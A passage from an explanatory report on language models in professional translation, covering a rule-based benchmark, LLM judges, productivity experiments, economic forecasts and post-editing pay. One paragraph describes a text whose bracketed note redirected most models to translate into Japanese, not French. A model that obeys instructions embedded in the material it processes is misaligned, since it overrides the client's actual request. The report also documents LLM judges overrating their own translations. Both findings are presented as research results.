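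Metaphor is the most common label, with 1,082 examples, followed by cultural references and words with several meanings. In a second set of labels, for the level of language involved, 3,122 concern the meanings of words and only 393 concern syntax. Grammar now seems to be a minor source of failure, at least among the things contributors thought to try.

Sometimes the system misinterprets the source. The Hindi phrase *unnees bees ka phark*, literally "a difference between nineteen and twenty", means hardly any difference. Llama 4 Maverick translated it into English as a difference of "19-20 thousand", and kept the numbers in Czech too. In other cases, the difficulty comes from the target language. The nurses example would cause no trouble in Chinese, which has no grammatical gender. Zouhar and colleagues tried moving 100 examples into five other target languages. On average, 31 per cent passed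 both the automatic checks and human review, and examples with a difficult source idiom passed more often than those that depended on the grammar of the original target language.

Some examples are closer to puzzles than to paid work. The guidelines ask for realistic texts, but contributors become co-authors once they have ten accepted examples, so they have a reason to look for tricks. Few clients will need "Thr r nl 4 lft" translated into German. The error message, by contrast, is an everyday problem for software translators. The human solution was *Nicht gespeichert* ("not saved"), which drops the request to try again. Only three labels in the collection concern length limits, so its mix of difficulties doesn't match that of professional work.

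In at least one example, the older kind of software does better than most of the language models. The text was to be translated into French, but it begins with a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models followed the note and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate translated the whole text, including the note, into French. A model that is good at following a client's instructions may also follow instructions that are only part of the text.

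### The same translations, graded without the rules

The human translations passed 90 to 99.9 per cent of the time, largely because a text couldn't enter the benchmark unless its human translation passed. The person who wrote the translation also wrote the rules, so they knew about the trap. The reviewers judged that an expert could avoid it, but Zouhar and colleagues had no independent translator attempt the texts without seeing the rules. Professionals might well fall into some of the same traps, especially when in a hurry.

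To compare the translations when the grader doesn't have the rules, Zouhar and colleagues asked the same six language models to act as generic LLM judges, which score a translation from 0 to 100 using only general guidelines. They also had 22 people fluent in both languages grade a sample of 317 examples in 19 language pairs, using WMT's side-by-side method, first without the rules and then again with them.

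| Translator | Pass rate with rules, range over six verifiers (%) | Average score from six generic judges | Annotators without rules | Annotators with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90–100 | 77 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44 | 84 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18 | 81 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22 | 78 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 7–12 | 76 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
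| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3–10 | 76 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1–4 | 60 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

All six generic judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translations, by 4.5 to 10.2 points. GPT-5.4 Mini also scored Google Translate slightly higher (62.8) than the human translations (62.0). When given the rules, the same model passed 3.7 per cent of Google's translations and 91.3 per cent of the human ones. One of the automatic metrics, a version of Comet that works without a reference translation, ranked the human translations below all 29 systems.

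Without the rules, the annotators preferred the human translations by only 4.4 points. A score of 77 means that a translation needs light proofreading, so they thought Gemini had done quite well on texts where it usually breaks a rule. With the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points. The annotators had presumably missed some errors at first, and may have seen others but considered them minor until they read a rule that made them decisive. The second round therefore partly measures how far the annotators adopted the views of the contributors, who had written the competing human translations, about what matters.

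The sample is small, but the annotators put the seven translators in the same order both times. All six verifiers give that order too, except for one pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The generic judges' rankings match it much less closely. So the rules seem to give a reliable ranking, though the size of the human lead depends heavily on how much weight a reader gives the errors the rules target.

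### Why models overrate their own translations

Generic judges also tend to prefer their own output. Zouhar and colleagues measured this by taking the average rank other models gave a model's translation, subtracting the rank the model itself gave it, and dividing by the number of models. If the others ranked Gemma 4's translation sixth out of ten and Gemma ranked it third, the result would be (6 − 3)/10, or 30 per cent. Gemma's actual figure was 27.7 per cent, and those of four other models were between 9.7 and 19.8 per cent.

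One likely reason is that a model has no more information when grading its own work than it had when translating. If it misread the nurses as women and wrote *sestry*, it will probably mark *sestry* as correct. Qwen 3.7 Flash gave its own translations an average of 86.2, higher than it gave any other system or the humans. With the rules, it passed 7.5 per cent of them. The rules reduced all five models' preference for their own work, to between 4.4 and 9.0 per cent, because they point to an error that the model can check for.

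The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a negative figure, −8.3 per cent, even though it gave its own translations an average of 95.3, more than it gave any others. Other models already rank Gemini's translations near the top, which leaves little room for Gemini to rank them higher, so the measure probably doesn't work well for the strongest system.

### Producing a good translation and noticing the problem

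Zouhar and colleagues then put the rules in the translation prompt, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. When the models instead wrote their own rules for each text and translated with those, the average rose only to 13.0 per cent.

Some of the rise to 89.8 per cent comes from models copying the answer. The rule for the conference paper lists the acceptable German words, *Artikel* and *Paper*. Another rule explains that *babka* means a pastry in that text (in several Slavic languages it can also mean a grandmother). A model that passes after reading such a rule may not have known the right word before. But the nurse rule excludes *sestra* without suggesting a replacement, so the model has to find a masculine word itself. A rule that asks for a creative pun doesn't supply the pun either. In cases like these, the model could already produce a good translation but didn't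 notice that the obvious one was wrong.

The same failure explains why the models' own rules helped so little. A model that has not identified the nurses as men has no basis for writing a rule about gender. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning. The same problem arose when contributors submitted rules written by a language model, and reviewers usually rejected these rules as too general or as missing the main difficulty.

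*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) finds that newer models have the same weakness, although they make much better use of help. The study used the subtitles of five Soviet comedies, which contain 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation. The researchers took these lines from an online poll of fans rather than choosing ones that models fail on. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the subtitles into English with no help, with a list of the famous lines, or with the list and a short, human-approved explanation of each line. In another version, the models searched the web for the famous lines and wrote the explanations themselves.

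In one film, a kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a menacing little rhyme. Without help, the models almost always translated the meaning accurately but lost the rhyme. Once they knew from the list that the line was a famous quotation, they mostly rhymed it, even though the list gave no hint about rhyme. It only marked the line as deserving more attention than those around it, which an experienced subtitler would be expected to notice. When Opus 5.5 also had the approved explanation, it rhymed "grim and gruff" with "I know my stuff".

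With the approved explanations, GPT-6 Sol came close to the human reference translations on most of the films. When the models did their own research, they found most of the famous lines, but their explanations helped less than the human ones, which took a person less than a day per film. A weakness of the grading is that the same researcher approved the explanations for the English translations and graded the results, although she couldn't see which prompt produced each translation.

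An explanation can also make a translation worse. With explanations, the older GPT-5.2's error rate fell from the equivalent of 0.42 major errors per famous line to 0.20 in *Gentlemen of Fortune*, but rose from 0.08 to 0.22 in *The Pokrov Gates*. In the second film, one character scornfully calls another a "culinarian", meaning "some cook you are", and GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced the sarcasm with a plain insult such as "You helpless oaf!"

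Zamaraeva and colleagues found the same problem with automatic grading as the Last Translation Benchmark did. Three widely used metrics tended to rate translations of the famous lines made without an explanation among the best and those made with one among the worst, because the metrics favour wording close to the source. An LLM judge given the whole film didn't agree with the human grader, but when a judge was given the approved explanation and a reference translation of each line, its ranking of the prompts agreed well with hers.

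Better instructions can make up for some of this without giving away the answer. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT. GPT-5.4 with two standard grading prompts found about 45 per cent of the serious errors the experts marked. Another expert found 65 per cent, and the official WMT annotations contained 27 per cent. Popov and colleagues then wrote more detailed instructions, added sample translations in which several linguists had agreed on the errors, and merged the errors found by three models. This version found 82 per cent of the serious errors, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation.

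The judge's reports of serious errors were right slightly more often than the expert's, so it didn't achieve this result by flagging everything. However, it was worse than the expert at deciding which of two translations was better overall, with 69 per cent correct against 75. The WMT texts weren't chosen for errors that nearly every model makes, so this judge might do less well on the example of the two nurses.

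## Merali's experiments: professionals given models of different sizes

WMT and the Last Translation Benchmark measure the quality of a translation, but a client also pays for the hours it takes. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale University economist Ali Merali measured both quality and time by giving professional translators models of different strengths. The title refers to an earlier finding that language models get better at predicting text by a regular amount each time developers increase the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Merali wanted to know whether the people who use the models also get faster by a regular amount.

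### The translators

Merali recruited 300 translators on the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr, 100 each for translation into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience. They first translated one English text without any software, as a test of ability, and then five more, for which Merali randomly assigned them one of 13 models or no help. The experiment had 1,800 tasks in total, but only 108 of the 1,500 after the ability test were assigned no model.

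The texts were about 75 to 115 words long. They included summaries of economics papers, a parliamentary question about the price of straw and a literary passage about a couple drifting apart. Everyone who finished got $10, plus $2 for each translation with an average grade of at least 6 out of 7. Three experienced translators graded the translations and earned more if their grades were close to each other's.

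With a model of any size, the average time per text fell from ten minutes to just under seven. Grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that could be due to chance. Model size also mattered. The first column below gives Merali's estimates of the effect of a tenfold increase in training compute, and the second gives the effect of a hundredfold increase if the same percentages apply twice.

| Outcome | Tenfold compute | Hundredfold compute |
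|---|---|---|
| Time per text | −12.3% | −23% |
| Grade, in standard deviations | +0.18 | +0.36 |
| Earnings per minute | +16.1% | +35% |

If each tenfold increase multiplies the time taken by 0.877, a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 0.877 × 0.877 = 0.77, a saving of 23 per cent. Merali instead fitted a straight line to the times in seconds. On that line, each tenfold increase saves 51 seconds of an average 414, so a hundredfold increase saves 25 per cent. The models in the experiment spanned a little more than a hundredfold range, so the data cover an increase of that size but not much more.

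The earnings figure is the least reliable of the three. A translator who won the bonus got $3.67 for a text, which is 53 cents a minute at the average pace. Merali reports average earnings of $1.18 a minute, so some very quick submissions must have raised the average a lot.

### Did the weaker translators gain four times as much?

Merali's 2024 registration of the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, listed the comparison between weaker and stronger translators as a main outcome before the experiment began. Merali divided the translators into a slower and a faster half by how long they took on the first text. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved 21.1 per cent of their time and the faster half saved 4.9 per cent. The claim of a fourfold difference comes from these figures.

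The ratio is correct for the seconds saved (about 90 against 21), but both percentages seem to be based on the same overall average time. Merali's regression implies that the slower half took about ten minutes per text with a model and the faster half about four. The savings are therefore roughly 15 per cent of the slower half's own time and 9 per cent of the faster half's. The slower half probably still gained more, but the estimate for the faster half is so imprecise that the two could have gained equally.

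Speed is also an odd measure of skill. Merali excluded people whose first translation was poor, but among the rest, a careful translator who checked every term would count as less skilled than a faster, careless one.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

In December 2025, a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2025), extended the design to other professions. The participants were over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, recruited mostly through the research platform Prolific, and about 90 per cent of applicants failed the screening. Each participant did a task that took about 26 minutes, either without a model or with one of 13, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. They earned $15, and another $15 if an experienced member of their profession rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

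In one task, a data analyst had to decide from test results whether an online grocer should change its checkout page. A manager might have to choose a steel supplier, or use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's report on Greece.

Access to a model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. Merali reports that it also raised earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81 per cent. Merali then estimated how results changed with the model's release date and found that each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period. Using that growth rate and the estimated effect of compute on time, Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and the remaining 44 per cent mainly to better algorithms.

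One problem with these figures is that Merali's regression treats people who had no model as if they had used one released in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. These people did about a third of the tasks. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, the regression would still show a downward slope, because all the slow, unaided work is at the start of the timeline. The figure of 8 per cent a year therefore mixes the benefit of better models with the benefit of having one at all.

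The estimate for compute avoids this problem because it leaves out the unaided group, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The division into 56 and 44 per cent comes from subtracting this uncertain estimate from the mixed one, so it isn't very reliable.

Models helped less with work that required other software or several steps, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. They raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on these tasks, where the gain could be due to chance. Participants had only a text chat, and the models couldn't open the spreadsheet, so the result is weak evidence about current systems that can.

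### How far translation predicts other work

In Merali's headline results, each tenfold increase in compute saves translators 12.3 per cent of their time and the other professionals about 6 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the one for translators comes from a regression on seconds and the other from a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very slow people. The paper on translators also reports a logarithmic regression, which gives a smaller saving.

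| Effect of tenfold compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time, as Merali reports it | −12.3% | about −6% |
| Time, both from logarithmic regressions | −8.9% | −5.9% |
| 95% interval for the line above | −15% to −2% | −16% to +6% |
| Grade out of 7, people using a model | +0.25 | −0.03 (analysis and writing only) |

With the same method, the gap shrinks to three percentage points and the intervals overlap almost entirely. We can't tell from these experiments whether translation speeds up more than other office work as models grow.

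The two experiments differ more clearly on quality. Translators with larger models got better grades, but in the second experiment, people doing analysis and writing got about 4.35 whichever model they had. When Merali had graders score the models' own answers to the same tasks, the grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged above 6 on their own, so people using them handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

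Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves, and that they otherwise bring it down towards their own level. Another possibility is that they asked for help with parts of the task and never saw a complete answer as good as the one the graders saw. The experiment wasn't designed to find out which explanation is right. Either way, a better model doesn't automatically produce better work once a professional is involved, even if it did for short translations. Merali gives no grades for the models' unedited translations, so we don't know whether the translators improved on them.

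### From task times to the US economy

Both papers end with a forecast of how much language models will raise US productivity over a decade, 6.9 per cent in the first and about 20 per cent in the second. The forecasts adapt a method from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), based on a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

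| Input | Acemoglu | Merali 2024 | Merali 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving or productivity gain per task | 27% | 61.2% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Product of the four | 0.7% | 6.9% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's 27 per cent is the average of two early results, a 40 per cent time saving in business writing and a 14 per cent gain in customer support. Merali's first paper adjusts both for model size. In the translation data, a model like the one in the customer-support study gave 54.9 per cent of the benefit of the largest model, so Merali divides 14 by 0.549 and gets 25.5 per cent for the best models of 2024. The same adjustment raises the business-writing figure from 40 to 54.9 per cent. Merali then extrapolates the trend to models trained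 with 10³⁰ operations, which the research institute Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, and gets an average of 61.2 per cent.

This extends the line about five powers of ten beyond the largest models in the experiment, although the models tested spanned only a little over two. If the line continued, a translation would take no time at all at around 10³³ operations, so the line has to flatten somewhere. The method also assumes that gains in other work grow with model size in the same proportion as in translation. Merali's second experiment doesn't confirm this, since its grades didn't rise with compute.

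Most of the difference from Acemoglu's forecast, though, comes from another assumption, that firms can profitably automate every exposed task. This raises the forecast from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent before any improvement in the models, and better models then raise it to 6.9 per cent. Merali makes this assumption because the computing for nearly 1,400 translations cost less than a dollar. Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, where firms may have to buy cameras, so it could well be too low for text. But the computing cost doesn't include connecting the model to a firm's systems, checking the results and having someone take responsibility for errors.

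The second paper starts from the 81 per cent rise in earnings per minute and adds five years of time savings at 8 per cent a year: 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751, a gain of 175 per cent. The 81 per cent is doubtful because it comes from dividing a gain of $0.56 by $0.69, the regression's baseline for just one type of task. The people without a model averaged $0.98, and the gain before adjusting for task type was $0.49, or 50 per cent.

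The average time fell by only about 9 per cent, which could be chance, so even 50 per cent overstates the time saved. Both figures can be correct because very quick workers greatly raise average earnings per minute. If one person finishes a $15 task in 5 minutes and another takes 45, their earnings average $1.67 a minute, but $15 divided by their average time of 25 minutes is only $0.60 a minute.

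The last step also contains an error that greatly changes the result. Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage fall in cost, which can't be 175 per cent. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 64 per cent less time for each task. Putting 64 per cent into the formula gives 7.2 per cent for the decade. Starting from the 9 per cent fall in average time gives 4.5 per cent, and restoring Acemoglu's limit on profitable automation gives about 1 per cent.

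The true figure could be higher than any of these. Merali calls the forecasts possible lower bounds because the formula leaves out new kinds of work and faster scientific research. The formula also ignores any shift in spending towards the tasks that become cheaper, and its share of exposed work may be too low. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts that share at 40 per cent of labour income, but limits how much of the work firms will find feasible and profitable to automate. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarises the Penn Wharton forecast: AI affects about 10 per cent of GDP in the short run and 15 per cent after two decades, with labour-cost savings of 25 per cent that could grow to 40.

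In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026 expected AI to be much better by 2030 but US productivity to stay close to its historical trend. Most of them therefore seem to expect that firms will adopt AI slowly, or save little when they do. Merali's experiments are useful evidence about short tasks, but the 20 per cent forecast doesn't follow from them.

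### Who gains more, weaker or stronger workers?

Merali's finding that slower translators gained more agrees with two studies from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals two writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. With ChatGPT, the average time fell from 27 minutes to 17. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points out of seven on the second, while people with high grades only saved time. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

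The grades converged largely because people handed in what ChatGPT wrote. A third submitted its first answer unedited, most of the others made small changes, and longer editing didn't lead to better grades. If everyone submits much the same text, the grades will be similar whatever each person's own ability, so the convergence doesn't show that the weaker writers had learned to write.

Customer support provides better evidence of learning. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats. With the tool, agents resolved an average of 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the tool did as well after two months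 as agents without it did after more than six. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely.

Newer randomized experiments mostly find the same pattern. In Ni, Wang and colleagues' *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the online retailer Alibaba gave some of its customer-service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. The agents with the lowest ratings gained most. The top fifth got lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents handle several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat, which may have broken their concentration.

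In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. The more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Participants then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI for the email did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used it.

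The pattern can also reverse. Cruces and colleagues list several cases, including a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the benefit. In a trial of AI advice for small businesses in Kenya, the stronger entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested people who were teaching themselves a technical subject. The benefit depended on how well they could get useful answers out of the model and check them, and people who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited.

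A likely explanation comes from *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such experiments, which reports that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. A support agent can send a good suggested reply as it is, but a Kenyan shopkeeper who gets ten pieces of advice has to know which one suits the shop.

Merali's translators were closer to the support agents, since they had a short text and no client to satisfy. A translator working on a contract or a game script has to notice where a fluent draft is wrong, and a stronger translator should be better at that. No experiment like Merali's has shown this. In the 2025 registration for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali listed the comparison by ability as a main outcome of the follow-up and planned to include solicitors and software engineers. The finished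 paper covers neither profession and doesn't report the comparison.

### Earnings in an experiment and pay in a market

The translators' earnings per minute rose because Merali paid them the same amount per text however quickly they worked. Once every translator has the same model, competition can lower prices until clients receive the whole gain.

However, the price falls by the same amount for all translators. By the estimates above, a tenfold increase in compute saves slower translators 15 per cent of their time and faster ones 9 per cent. If competition then lowers the price per text by 13 per cent, about the average saving, slower translators earn 2 per cent more per minute, while faster ones earn 4 per cent less despite being more productive than before.

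New competitors could push pay down further. Noy and Zhang point out that if using the model takes only basic knowledge, many more people can do the job, and wages may fall even as productivity rises. If the work still needs an expert to check the output, experts remain scarce and their pay could go up. The effect on translators' pay may differ between product descriptions and court documents.

A smaller gap between workers in one job doesn't guarantee less inequality overall either. Acemoglu shows in theory that AI can raise the productivity of low-skilled workers in some tasks and still increase inequality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't observe wages or hiring, and note that the company might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by automating the work completely.

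## Post-editing: what translators do and earn when a machine drafts first

Translation agencies, unlike Merali, usually pay less per word when they supply a machine draft for the translator to correct. The translator earns more per hour only if the time per word falls by a larger percentage than the rate.

### How a document moves through an agency

Suppose a manufacturer updates the English manual for a medical device and orders it in French. The agency's software splits the text into segments, mostly single sentences, and looks each one up in a translation memory, which stores the agency's earlier translations. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, describe this process at their employer, the translation company Welocalize. If the manual had the same mix as their test material, 360 of every 1,000 segments would match a stored sentence exactly, and the software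 would reuse the old translation. Another 190 would be "fuzzy" matches, at least 75 per cent similar to a stored sentence. A person has already approved the stored translations, so the main task left for a person here is to notice when one no longer fits.

The other 450 segments go to a machine translation system for a first draft. Clients in defence, finance or patents may forbid sending text to an online service. *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II* (Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues, 2026) tested models that run on a single consumer graphics card, using over 1,000 sentences from a medical guide. On automatic metrics, the best of these models matched or beat GPT-5.2 but scored below the best commercial translation services. A freelancer with confidential work can therefore get a usable draft, though someone has to choose the model and keep the files offline.

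At Welocalize, a large language model corrects the machine drafts and the fuzzy matches. It gets the source, the draft, the client's style rules and similar sentences that people have already reviewed. Human post-editors used to make these corrections, and now they increasingly work on drafts that a model has already corrected.

Quality estimation programs score a translation without a reference to compare it with. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that translation companies widely use these scores to decide which segments need attention. But the scores can mislead. When professionals edited biomedical texts, human graders found a large improvement, while scores from the program tested in the study showed almost none. An agency would therefore take a serious risk if it let this program decide which medical segments can skip editing.

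The post-editor then compares the remaining segments with the source and corrects errors in meaning, terminology and style. Finally, someone checks the whole document, including the layout. Software can catch a missing number at this stage, but a person must decide whether the manual is fit to deliver, and the agency is responsible for it. If the agency follows the ISO standard for human translation, a second translator also revises the text.

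### How much the model's corrections help

Nunziatini and Speroni tested the system on 71,262 segments of client work, mostly product, marketing and support texts, translated from English into ten languages. They compared five ways of translating each segment, first with automatic metrics and then with 60 professional translators. The translators judged a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced each version, marking errors and sorting the versions into three ranks, with ties allowed.

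| System | Edits per 100 words | Ranked in top group | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, corrected by the model | 12 | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Welocalize's usual mix of stored and machine drafts, corrected by the model | 11 | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Google Translate | 21 | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| The model translating directly | 20 | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
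| DeepL | 22 | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

Correcting Google's drafts removed about a third of the serious errors. But the usual production mix had slightly more serious errors than uncorrected Google Translate. The likely cause is the fuzzy matches, which made up 19 per cent of the segments but 33 per cent of the serious errors. For example, if the old manual said to charge the battery for three hours and the new one says five, the stored translation is fluent and uses the client's terms, but it has one wrong word that a model or a tired editor can easily miss.

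The production system does much better in the first column than in the translators' rankings. That column counts the changes needed to turn a system's output into a version that human editors had produced. If those editors started from drafts like the production system's, their version would resemble its output for that reason alone.

Welocalize sells this system, and in the test the model had glossaries and examples while Google Translate and DeepL had neither. Nobody measured editing time, so the results don't show how many hours the corrections save. The production system averaged 0.33 major or critical errors per segment in texts about medical devices and 0.09 in marketing, which suggests that human editors matter more for the medical texts, though the medical sample was small.

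### Does highlighting likely errors help the editor?

A program that can predict where a draft is wrong could highlight those words and save the editor some searching. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six, three per language, corrected the drafts first, and one set of highlights marked the words that at least two of the three had changed. Another 24 then edited the same biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Some saw no highlights, some saw those based on the first editors' changes, and others saw highlights from one of two programs. One program was trained on human error annotations, and the other marked words for which the translation system's uncertainty was high. The remaining 12 graded the results.

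No type of highlight made editors consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more. Two-thirds of the editors given highlights were slower with them on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors stop to check a highlighted medical term but can fix a highlighted clumsy phrase in seconds.

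The effect on quality was just as uneven. The table gives the average number of errors, minor and major together, that graders found in 148 segments.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine draft | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with highlights from the trained program | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with highlights from the system's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |
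| Edited with highlights from earlier editors | 44 | 120 |

Ordinary post-editing removed only about a third of the errors in Italian and a quarter in Dutch. Each figure for edited text is an average over only three editors, so one careless person could change it a lot. Many of the remaining errors concerned style, where a grader may object to a phrase the editor thought was fine, but post-edited text can't be assumed to be free of errors.

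Highlights did help editors correct the worst mistakes. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these than editors without. Most of those with highlights said the highlights hadn't helped them find anything they would have missed.

The drafts came from NLLB, an older specialised system, and the editing screen had no translation memory, glossary or spellchecker. An editor checking a modern model's draft would probably find fewer errors, which could make accurate highlights more useful and inaccurate ones more annoying.

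### How agencies price the work

Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, asked 176 freelancers in Belgium about their work in the summer of 2024. Agencies paid by the source word in 63 of the 79 post-editing arrangements the freelancers described, and by the hour in nine. Yet 59 of the 81 freelancers who were asked which method was best preferred to be paid by the hour. From English into French, agencies paid an average of 5 cents a word for post-editing, 44 per cent less than the average of 9 cents for translation, though each average comes from only 12 people.

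Take a text of 2,000 words and a translator who writes 400 words an hour from scratch. At the Belgian rates, this is what the translator earns for different amounts of time saved:

| Work | Time saved | Hours | Words per hour | Fee | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch | – | 5.0 | 400 | €180 | €36.00 |
| Post-editing | 20% | 4.0 | 500 | €100 | €25.00 |
| Post-editing | 30% | 3.5 | 571 | €100 | €28.57 |
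| Post-editing | 44% | 2.8 | 720 | €100 | €36.00 |
| Post-editing | 60% | 2.0 | 1,000 | €100 | €50.00 |

The translators in Merali's study saved about 30 per cent of their time with a model. A translator with that saving would get through 43 per cent more words per hour but, at the lower rate per word for post-editing, would earn 21 per cent less per hour. To earn as much per hour as before, they would have to work 80 per cent faster.

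Discounts can lower the fee further. In 80 per cent of the post-editing arrangements with agencies, the translator earned less for segments that resembled stored translations. If 400 of the 2,000 words earned half the rate, the fee would be €90, and the translator who saves 30 per cent of the time would earn €25.71 an hour. Welocalize's system sometimes made its worst errors in such segments, so a discount based on similarity doesn't necessarily reflect the work involved.

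Paying by the word also makes the translator bear the risk of a bad draft. If the draft is poor, the translator works longer for the same €100, and if it is very good, the translator can earn more per hour than before, at least until the agency cuts the rate. With hourly pay, the agency bears that risk and gets the benefit of good drafts. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about pricing.

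The software costs very little. Nunziatini and Speroni paid about $1 per language to run 600 segments through Google Translate, and about $0.40 to have the model translate them directly. At their average segment length, 600 segments come to about 4,700 words, and a Belgian post-editor would earn around €230 for editing them. An agency that wants to cut costs further would therefore save much more by paying editors less or skipping them than by finding cheaper software.

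### Surveys of pay and volume

Post-editing has spread quickly. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites European industry surveys in which the share of translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30 per cent in 2023 to over 50 per cent in 2025. About half of the Belgian freelancers offered post-editing, and among those who gave a figure, it averaged 27 per cent of their workload.

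Only 21 per cent of the Belgian respondents were satisfied with their post-editing income from agencies. For ordinary translation, 33 per cent were satisfied with what agencies paid, compared with 67 per cent for work they did directly for clients. The dissatisfaction is therefore partly with agencies in general, and respondents also complained about rates that hadn't risen for years. Across all their work, 38 per cent were satisfied with their income and 64 per cent with their job.

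Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Respondents more often agreed than disagreed that their work was moving from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 53 per cent weren't and the rest were undecided. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Linguists asked its members about their prospects for 2026. *How Are You Feeling About 2026?* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports that 42 per cent were pessimistic and nearly a third optimistic, but doesn't give the number of respondents.

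None of these surveys used a random sample. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, and translators who had already left the profession were less likely to hear about the surveys. The surveys are good evidence of how agencies price post-editing, but much weaker evidence of how many translators have lost income.

The broadest figures come from China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?") (樊, 2026) covers a speech in which Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, quoted a 2026 industry report. According to the report, companies now deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks entirely by technology and about 40 per cent as machine drafts that a person corrects. Among individual professionals, 99.1 per cent work with machines in some way.

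The first of these figures is close to the share of unedited text in the earlier calculation of translators' hours, but it can't be used directly in the formula. It counts tasks, so a one-page email may count as much as a book, and some of the tasks might never have gone to a paid translator.

The same report found that the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng warned against reading too much into the fall, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Some of the spending may have moved to those companies, which wouldn't help translators whose agencies lost the work. About 6.9 million people work in translation, and the number is growing by 0.9 per cent a year, so there's no sign yet of a mass exit, though a headcount doesn't show how much work each person gets.

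### What individual translators report

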